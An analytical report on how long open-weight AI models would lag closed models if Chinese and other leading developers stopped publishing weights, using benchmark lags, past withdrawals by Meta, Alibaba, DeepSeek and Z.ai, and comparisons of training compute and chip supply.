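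Lag does not rise in proportion to the drop in score in this table. GLM-5.1 is less than two points below Kimi K2.6, but its lag is over three months longer because no closed model between August and November 2025 improved on GPT-5 by that much. Magistral Small is almost eight points below gpt-oss-120b but only three months further behind. Closed models gained those points quickly in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

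Epoch's table has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the table alone can't show that DeepSeek was irrelevant to the top position. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) does include a score for it. On the firm's main index at the end of April, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, tied for first among open models at 54 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model, had 60. MiMo V2.5 Pro is also missing from Epoch's table. If it had been included, leaving out Moonshot along with DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably have made little difference.

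If Alibaba and DeepSeek had stopped releasing weights, open models would have been four months further behind at the end of August 2025, but no further behind by the spring of 2026. In August 2025 the best open model in Epoch's table was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8 and lagged by four and a half months. Without the two companies' models, the best open model with a score was gpt-oss-120b, which lagged by eight and a half months. Moonshot and Z.ai had closed that gap by the spring of 2026.

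### Why 17 months is probably too long

The estimate of a 17-month lag if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights assumes that gpt-oss-120b was the best open model from outside China in May 2026, which it probably wasn't. Google had released the weights of Gemma 4 31B in April, but Epoch had too few benchmark results to score it. On 31 May Nvidia announced the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave it 48 points and named Gemma 4 31B, with 39, as the next strongest American open model. If Gemma 4 was already ahead of gpt-oss-120b, the lag without Chinese developers was shorter than 17 months, but Epoch and Artificial Analysis use different scales, so their scores don't show by how much.

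Most of the 17 months was also waiting time. When gpt-oss-120b came out, it was seven and a half months behind o1. The other ten months built up afterwards because no higher-scoring open-weight model from outside China followed it. A single release can greatly reduce a lag made up mainly of waiting, but a model that is already far behind when it comes out means its developer has trouble keeping up.

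Epoch's error bars are wide. The interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135.3 to 148.0. If closed models' scores are taken as exact, the lower end matches o1-preview, which gives a lag of more than 20 months, and the upper end matches o3-pro, from June 2025, which gives a little under 12 months. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, since errors in the index tend to raise or lower many models together. The same rough method gives a lag of one to ten months for Kimi K2.6.

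Events since May offer a partial test. A forecaster who assumed that successors would stay 17 months behind would have expected one to reach Kimi K2.6's level on 29 April 2027. Amazon's Ergo had already passed that level by 1 December 2026, since it scored higher than any closed model released before Fable 5 in June, and the best closed models were already ahead of Kimi K2.6 in April. The forecast would have been five months too late, or more if another developer got there first. Using only the release lag of gpt-oss-120b, the forecaster would have predicted 7 July 2026. Both dates come from the same model's score but are almost ten months apart, so the forecast depends heavily on which lag is used.

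The test is only partial because Chinese developers kept publishing weights throughout those months, and Amazon could study them.

### Amazon's comparison of open models

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open models and five closed ones on 12 tests. Three of the tests are Amazon's own. They use tasks from its businesses, from retail to chip design, that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. The table below shows results for six of the 12 tests. The Briefcase figures are Elo ratings, and the rest are scores out of 100.

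| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's, held out) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's, held out) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 61.2 |
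| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 69.5 |
| Briefcase-AA | 1615 | 1672 | 1527 | 1347 | 1281 | 1135 | 1797 |

Ergo scores seven points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on AI SWE, the held-out programming test, and also leads on Amazon's other two held-out tests. If those tests are the right measure, an American developer had already passed the best Chinese open model by 1 December, so the lag would not have grown at first if Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights two days later.

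The public tests suggest otherwise, as Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Ergo on eight of the nine. The difference is large on Terminal-Bench Science, where models do scientific work through a command line and automated checks decide whether they succeeded. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 70 tasks in five fields for this test, so the 14-point gap between the two open models is about ten tasks. Both are far behind Opus 5.5 on it, but they are ahead of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public programming test.

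The reversal may have occurred because Moonshot optimised its model for public tests, which would fit the earlier finding that open models do worse on private ones. Another possible explanation is that Amazon's engineers know what kind of work the company does. Keeping the test questions out of the training data prevents memorisation, but Amazon can still train its model on similar work. Amazon also ran most of the tests in the comparison, including most of those on its competitors' models.

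Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA independently, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on both. AutomationBench-AA is the more useful check because its 657 tasks are private. Models complete office work across simulated business applications, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-point lead on these private tasks is some evidence that it doesn't only look better on public ones, but it isn't conclusive because office work and programming are different skills. On balance, Raschka's ranking, which puts Ergo somewhat behind, seems a better starting point than Amazon's held-out results.

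The comparison has no DeepSeek or Qwen model in it, so it can't show what a narrow stop would do.

It does offer a rough check on Ergo's lag. Ergo scores higher on all 12 tests than GPT-5.5, which was the best closed model on general indices when OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, a little over seven months before Ergo. Ergo's release lag was therefore probably less than seven months, which agrees with the figure of 175 days. This check may understate the lag, because several of the tests measure long agentic tasks. Developers have concentrated on these tasks since the spring, so an older model can do badly on them without being equally far behind in other work.

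Terminal-Bench Science also shows that a score gap can be a poor measure of time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two closed models of the same generation, scored 6.3 and 9.0. The next closed generation scored above 60. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored within that range, so the 14 points between them could correspond to a few weeks of progress by closed models.

### If Amazon stopped too

The six-month figure for Chinese developers ceasing to release weights depends on one company. If they had stopped on 30 November, the day before Ergo came out, a different company would have succeeded them as the leading open-weight developer.

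In Amazon's table, Inkling 2 Small is ahead of GPT-5.5 on six of the 12 tests and behind on the other six. Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October, is ahead on eight. Both are therefore roughly at GPT-5.5's level, which the closed frontier reached about 224 days before 3 December. If one of their developers kept to that lag, it would reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 13 April 2027, seven weeks later than Amazon, and the lag would settle at a little over seven months. Meta's Muse Spark Open is further behind, with a higher score than GPT-5.5 on only four tests.

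This estimate is cruder than the one for Ergo because it rests on a single older model. The averages also hide large differences between skills. Mistral Large 4 does better than GPT-5.5 on office work and much worse on Amazon's programming test. The independent scores that Raschka collected in early November are just as uneven, with 40.6 out of 100 for Mistral Large 4 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, a user who needed a scientific assistant would be affected much more than one who needed an office assistant.

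The successors might also fall further behind than they are now, because they would no longer have the leaders' new weights to learn from. These calculations assume that their lags would stay the same.

The remaining developers may also speed up. In May the best American open model was Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA according to Amazon's table. Six months later Ergo scored 70.0 on the same test. Demand could also speed up development if customers who now download Chinese models switch to American or European ones. Amazon says customers asked for open weights because they want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. But a company with no strong open competitor could satisfy those customers with a weaker model or release models less often, so the effect of demand is uncertain.

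The rankings don't include enough data to estimate the lag if all the leading developers stopped releasing weights. In Amazon's comparison, every open model that scores close to Ergo comes from a developer that might stop. Most models from the remaining publishers have no scores. For example, Epoch's table lists OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, without an ECI score. The nearest available figure is Magistral Small's 20-month lag, but that model is small and was almost a year old.

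## What happened when leading developers withheld weights before

Since 2024, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have each held back their strongest weights or gone months without publishing a new flagship. Each time, other developers took the lead in open-weight models within months, and in two cases they already led before the weights were held back. But at least two close rivals were still publishing every time. The record of American developers alone is much worse, and it is a better guide to what happens when several leaders are missing at once.

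### Meta's slow exit

Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, was the last Meta model to lead the open-weight field. It scored 86 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, where the best model gets 100. About five months later, in December 2024, another developer's open model, DeepSeek V3, passed it with 94.1, just short of GPT-4o's 95.5.

Meta hadn't withdrawn anything by then. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an essay in favour of open models the month it released Llama 3.1, and the company kept releasing weights. It lost the lead because its next generation, Llama 4, disappointed. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged benchmark answers had contaminated the training data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and began hiring researchers on very large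 salaries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites reports that Meta was also considering dropping its largest Llama 4 model for a closed one.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. By then, DeepSeek V3 had been out for over 15 months, so Meta's decision couldn't hold back the world's best open-weight models.

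The five months DeepSeek took to pass Meta's model are still a useful comparison. Meta published no clearly stronger open model between July and December 2024, so DeepSeek had a fixed target, as a successor would if the leading developers stopped releasing weights. But DeepSeek was already a strong developer in July, and it could study Meta's weights.

Meta withheld its weights for about six months. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and a licence with "limited commercial terms".

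When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model, and Amazon's tests later found it well behind the best Chinese one. Its release therefore probably did not advance what the best open-weight models worldwide could do.

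### The American line after Llama

American open models fell much further behind than open models worldwide. Thirteen months passed between Llama 3.1 405B and the next strong American release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Llama 3.1 405B had a release lag of 71 days, and gpt-oss-120b had one of seven and a half months. By May 2026, with no stronger American open model released, the lag had grown to 17 months.

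Few American developers were releasing open models. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand tried to list the American open models of the previous year and came up with Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron and Llama 4. Lambert, who has trained open models, thought catching up was slow because training a model that people will use takes a lot of institutional expertise. This fits the experience of Amazon, which spent 11 months building its training infrastructure. A company that started from nothing when the leading developers stopped releasing weights would be unlikely to help in the first year.

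More American developers joined in 2026. In July, the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, the trillion-parameter Inkling. The newsletter Interconnects judged it strong "but not in the same class as Kimi K3", which Moonshot had launched the same month. Muse Spark Open followed in October and Amazon's Ergo in December.

In the July podcast, Lambert and Brand put Moonshot and Z.ai at the open frontier, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind and no American company in either group. Lambert guessed that one would join them by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. He was almost right about the date, but Amazon came closest. A forecast that relies on one particular successor deserves some suspicion, because even people who follow open models this closely couldn't name the strongest American developer five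 months ahead.

### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba came closer than Meta to stopping open-weight releases while it was ahead. At the end of August 2025, its Qwen3-235B was the best open model in Epoch's table. In September, the company released its first trillion-parameter model but withheld the weights, according to Hwang. Alibaba had usually sold its largest models only through its cloud business, so this wasn't a complete change of policy.

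In the spring of 2026, Alibaba began to close more of its range. In the three days to 2 April, it launched an image generator, the multimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni and the coding-agent model Qwen3.6-Plus, all without weights. The previous Omni model had been open. The Edge Singapore linked the closures to Alibaba's desire to make money from its flagship AI services. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its best models, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, while the weaker Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B remained free to download, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

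Whether the open frontier slowed depends on which closure it is measured from. From the end of August 2025 to 19 April 2026, the best open score in Epoch's table rose about half as fast as the closed frontier, and the lag under the strict rule grew from four and a half months to more than eight.

Alibaba's closed models probably explain little of this, although it looks like what a withdrawal would do. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked Alibaba eighth among laboratories with Qwen3.7-Max, below Moonshot in third and Z.ai in fifth, both with models that were open or about to be. Lambert also thought Alibaba's largest models had tended to be less impressive for their size than its small ones. An open Qwen3-Max might have led for some of those months, but Epoch's table is too incomplete to settle this.

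After the April closures, the best open-weight models improved faster. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, 18 days after Qwen3.6-Plus came out, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests of agents, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 72.4, a rise of 16 points in about two months. In July, Kimi K3 reduced the release lag to 95 days.

Kimi K3 may also have changed Alibaba's mind. The weekend after K3's launch on 16 July, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights too. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, noted that the company had not yet released benchmark results or weights.

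Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B late on 12 August, a little over three weeks after promising them, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). It was the first open release of a model in Qwen's Max class, according to the Qwen team's model card. In the card's results, the new model scored 56.6 on the long programming tasks of DeepSWE 1.1, compared with 21.6 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, but the two were almost level on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

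Alibaba's downloadable model handles only text, and the company reserves image input and some built-in tools for the hosted version. The release also doesn't seem to have raised the best performance among open models, since later that month Z.ai described Kimi K3 and its own GLM-5.3 as tied for first among them on Artificial Analysis's main index.

### A gap at DeepSeek and a delay at Z.ai

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026. It hadn't announced any change of policy, but the open frontier went without a new DeepSeek flagship between those releases, as it would in a short stop. Z.ai filled the gap with GLM-5. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 became the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index and that Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text), up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. By the time V4 Pro arrived, other companies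 led the open field.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

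According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. The score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. They had been public for seven weeks when China published its draft export controls in October, although EconoTimes reported the two events together.

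The new licence is stricter than the old one. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they can offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This doesn't affect the lag, since anyone can still download the weights, but it could limit how widely people use them.

The two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights made no difference to the overall lag, because Kimi K3 had the same index score, 60, and its weights had been public since 27 July, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) confirms. In cyber skills, where GLM-5.3 was ahead of other open models, the delay probably set the open frontier back by the full two weeks.

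Short delays before weights are released have become common. Kimi K3 was available only as a service for 11 days, which are counted in its release lag. Qwen3.8's weights came out more than three weeks after the model was announced. Lambert recalled that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours or days of finishing a model, or at most about a week. If these delays grew to two or three months, as Meta's did, they would add more to the lag than some complete withdrawals have, even if every developer kept publishing weights. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights could lengthen the delays.

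### How long replacement took

| Developer and last leading open model | What changed | Who next moved the open frontier | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Weak successor, then a closed flagship in April 2026 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 5 months after Llama 3.1 |
| Alibaba: Qwen3-235B, the best in August 2025 | Closed flagship in September 2025, more in April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 18 days after the April closures |
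| DeepSeek: V3.2, December 2025 (among the leaders) | No new flagship until April 2026 | GLM-5, early 2026 | About 4 months at most |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GLM-5.3 weights delayed from 14 to 28 August | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | None, as Kimi K3 was already out |

These waits start from different events, so their average would mean little. The 18-day wait after Alibaba's April closures mostly reflects when Moonshot scheduled its release of Kimi K2.6, which it must have been training long before 2 April. The wait for Kimi K2.6 was about seven months if counted from September 2025, when Alibaba first withheld a flagship after leading the open field, though open models weaker than Kimi K2.6 may have passed Qwen3-235B sooner.

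In each case, a rival was only a little way behind. When the best open developer stops releasing weights, the time it takes for another open model to match it depends on how far behind the second-best open developer is. That gap was small throughout 2026. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's index and open models held the next four.

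### Why a joint exit would be different

If the five best open developers stopped releasing weights at the same time, the wait for a replacement would depend on how far behind the sixth-best developer was. The short replacement times don't measure that distance, because the sixth-best developer never had to fill the gap.

Open-weight developers came closest to a joint exit in early April 2026, when Meta and Alibaba withheld the weights of their new models within a week of each other. In *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, Chang saw a broader industry shift towards closed or partly closed models. According to Hwang's summary, the South China Morning Post counted Z.ai among the companies holding back their latest work. But Alibaba was the only leading open-weight developer that had really left. Meta had lost its leading position long before, Z.ai released GLM-5.1 with open weights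 on 7 April, and Moonshot and DeepSeek both published new flagships that month.

The American record is a better guide to what happens when leading developers withhold their weights. It is imperfect because American developers could study new Chinese weights throughout and had to compete with Chinese models for users.

A joint exit would also remove some of the pressure that has brought companies back to releasing weights, because a company that withheld its weights would have less to fear from competitors if there were no strong open model on the market. Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8 within days of Kimi K3's launch. In August, 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026) linked to an analysis arguing that capable open alternatives make it hard for closed providers to keep their prices high. Zuckerberg presented Meta's return as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune (2026).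 A year earlier, Baidu had given up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

The first company to release weights again would face no competition from other leading open models. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers originally opened their models to win users, attention and feedback, and a company releasing weights alone would get more of all three. If the developers had all stopped for commercial reasons, the halt might therefore end within a few model releases. A government-ordered halt could last much longer, because the companies would not be free to resume.

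The evidence comes from four companies over little more than two years, and the cases aren't independent. Moonshot or Z.ai filled the gap in all three 2026 cases, so those mostly reflect the single fact that two strong Chinese companies kept releasing weights. DeepSeek filled the gap in Meta's case, but that replacement would also be lost if Chinese companies stopped doing so.

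## Computing power of the developers who would remain

If only the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, their successors could include Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, which can obtain far more AI chips than the companies they would replace. If every developer near the frontier stopped, the successors would be small companies and non-profits, and a leading closed developer would probably have at least 20 times as much computing power as any of them. The most important figure is how much computing power a successor can spare for research, which is hard to find for a company like Amazon because it rents chips to other developers, including its closed competitors.

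### Training, experiments and serving users

An AI developer needs chips to run experiments, to train the final version of each model and to serve users afterwards. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used for the final training run most accurately, because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Experiments include trying new designs on small models, comparing mixtures of training data and testing new kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as well as failed training runs. Serving users brings in money and feedback but doesn't improve the model by itself.

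Experiments matter most for keeping up, because they show a developer which changes would give it a better model for the same money, but small tests can mislead. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that some inventions, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. A developer that can only afford small tests may therefore reject a method that would have helped at full scale, or adopt one that works only in small tests.

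AI companies, including poorer ones, spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Ho. MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can read about other companies' methods and use those companies' models. If copying removed the need for experiments, companies so short of chips would presumably run fewer. Ho thinks copying and distillation help poorer developers but probably don't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

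Open developers may have a small advantage over closed ones because other companies can host their models and serve some of the users, which leaves the developers more of their own chips for research. But the hosting companies keep the revenue from those users, which the developers could have spent on more chips.

The ratio of closed to open developers' research compute can change even if no one buys more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses 66% of its compute for research into more capable models, then 20% after it agrees to slow down. The ratio of its research compute to that of a developer with less compute would fall by more than two-thirds if the other developer's research compute and the company's total compute stayed the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside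 frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their compute. If both closed and open developers did so, outsiders could calculate the research ratio directly.

### Compute for one training run

Epoch AI estimates training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. It labels its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. The last column of the table shows GPT-5's compute divided by each model's.

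| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Ratio to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6×10^25 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5×10^25 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7×10^24 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 13 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4×10^24 | 15 |
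| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 16 |

There seems to be no public estimate of the computing used to train Ergo or Kimi K3, but a standard formula gives a rough one for Ergo. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active.

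Amazon's token count for Ergo is unavailable. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch's compute estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, implies about 36 trillion. If Amazon used a similar amount, training Ergo took between 9.4×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 operations, or roughly 10^25. Reinforcement learning would add to that.

Training Kimi K3 probably took more than the 5.8×10^24 operations used for K2.5, because open developers' training runs have been growing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, took more than twice as much compute as V3.2. Any estimate of how much more compute K3 took than K2.5 would be a guess.

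These compute figures are a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5×10^26 operations, more than seven times GPT-5's, but Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150. DeepSeek V3.2 scored four points higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, but it came out nine months later, so DeepSeek could use better methods.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, according to Amazon, and 55 billion of them are active, the same number as in Ergo. If Nvidia used a similar amount of text, the initial training of the two models took about the same compute. But Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's held-out programming test and Nemotron scored 4.1. The test suits the work Ergo was built for, and Ergo came out six months later, but a gap that wide must come largely from how each company used its compute.

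### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its training runs were smaller than most outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

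A Claude model trained with 10^26 operations would have used about ten times as much compute as Ergo or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ratio was smaller for the many Claude models that used less. It may be larger for Anthropic's biggest models, since "most" allows exceptions. The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the Mythos and Fable models could have exceeded 10^26, and used a hypothetical figure of 3×10^26 for Fable 5, which would be about 30 times Ergo's compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will use about 1.5×10^27 operations, which would raise the ratio to about 150 if open developers' training runs stayed the same size.

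Kaplan explains the small runs by saying that better methods have contributed most to recent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

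A poorer developer can afford a training run close in size to Anthropic's, but not the research that made Anthropic's run so productive. Final runs of similar size are weaker evidence that two developers are evenly matched when those runs make up a smaller share of total compute.

Researchers often count chips in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming that a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^25 operations takes seven million chip-hours, or about 3,250 H100s for three months. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that run costs $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million. A well-funded start-up can pay for the smaller run, and perhaps the larger one, but it also has to pay for all the experiments that come first.

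### Whole compute budgets

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

These totals cover every use, including serving customers. Anthropic probably serves more customers than either Chinese company, so its lead in computing power for research may be smaller. But the comparison is with 2025, and American companies have been building data centres quickly since then.

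Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a lag of about six months. A developer can therefore keep the lag that small despite a ratio of 10 or 20, at least while other strong developers also publish their weights and methods. Assuming the same for a company with Z.ai's budget would be riskier once the others had stopped.

The ratio may also be growing. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 times for models from elsewhere. If both trends continued, the ratio would grow by about two-thirds each year. But the data end in January 2025, and Anthropic's statement suggests that the largest runs no longer grow so steadily. In April 2026, Ho guessed that the gap in overall compute, as opposed to single runs, had not changed much.

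AI models now do some of the research, so a company with more chips can add the equivalent of extra staff by running more copies of its best model on its own research problems. In April, Ho thought the effect was noticeable at most, but expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor developers within a few years even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

### Chips available in China

In a narrow stop, Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai would take the lead, so China's chip supply would limit how fast the open frontier could move. In a Chinese stop, the American companies that took over would need more chips than that supply provides to do better.

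In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat these could rem, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. Their estimate for four buildings with dense cooling, three of which were already running, was 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

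Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

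The ratio of fourteen compares two data centre sites, not the total compute of a closed leader and an open developer. Huawei sells capacity at Horinger to a range of customers, and a large AI company can use several sites. Even so, Horinger is big enough for any training run that an open developer is known to have made. At the rate assumed earlier, it could complete 10^25 operations in under four days and 10^26 in about five weeks, if one developer had the whole site and the Huawei chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. China's shortage of computing power therefore affects experiments and serving users more than the final training run.

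The national totals are also far apart. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100s each, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, with or without permission from the US government. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is over five times the power of the Horinger buildings, and Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt. An estimate based only on Huawei's chips would greatly understate Chinese developers' computing power.

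Little is known about how these chips are divided among companies. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report of one deal, in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, the deal would provide the equivalent of 640 H100s. Training Kimi K2.5 on those alone would take almost nine months, so Moonshot must get most of its compute elsewhere.

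Some of the remaining developers' computing power comes from abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and predicts that this gap would grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all access to overseas compute. Moonshot had the best open model in early December, so American restrictions could slow progress at the open frontier even if no developer changed its policy on weights. The restrictions would matter even more after a narrow stop, because fewer other companies could release open models during the longer gaps.

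The size of the models a developer can build depends on how its chips are connected as well as how many it has. A very large model has to be spread over several chips that exchange data quickly. Older servers link eight chips, while newer Nvidia systems link 72. A developer with thousands of the older servers can train and run models of about a trillion parameters, but would find much larger ones slow and expensive. Huawei plans to link many more chips into single systems, and its success would affect how large Chinese open models can become.

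Alibaba is richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, so a narrow stop would remove one of the best-funded open developers. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in written testimony that Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Both companies run large cloud businesses, so these figures don't show how much they spend on their own models.

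### Amazon and the 11 months behind Ergo

Amazon is the clearest case of a rich company that joined the open developers late. Paul reports that Amazon built its training infrastructure in 11 months, and Faisal says Amazon formed the team behind Ergo 11 months before the release. Both figures therefore seem to cover the time from forming the team to finishing the model.

Amazon already had data centres and its own AI chips, called Trainium, and had trained a series of closed models called Nova. It could also study the best Chinese models' weights while it worked. A rich company without these advantages would probably need longer than 11 months.

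Meta took a similar time to recover from Llama 4. It began rebuilding its AI team in June 2025 and released Muse Spark ten months later. On Epoch's scores, Muse Spark was about two months behind the closed frontier when it came out, since the first model to pass its score of 155.1 was Claude Opus 4.6 in February. This supports the idea that a rich company with existing data centres can build a competitive model within a year.

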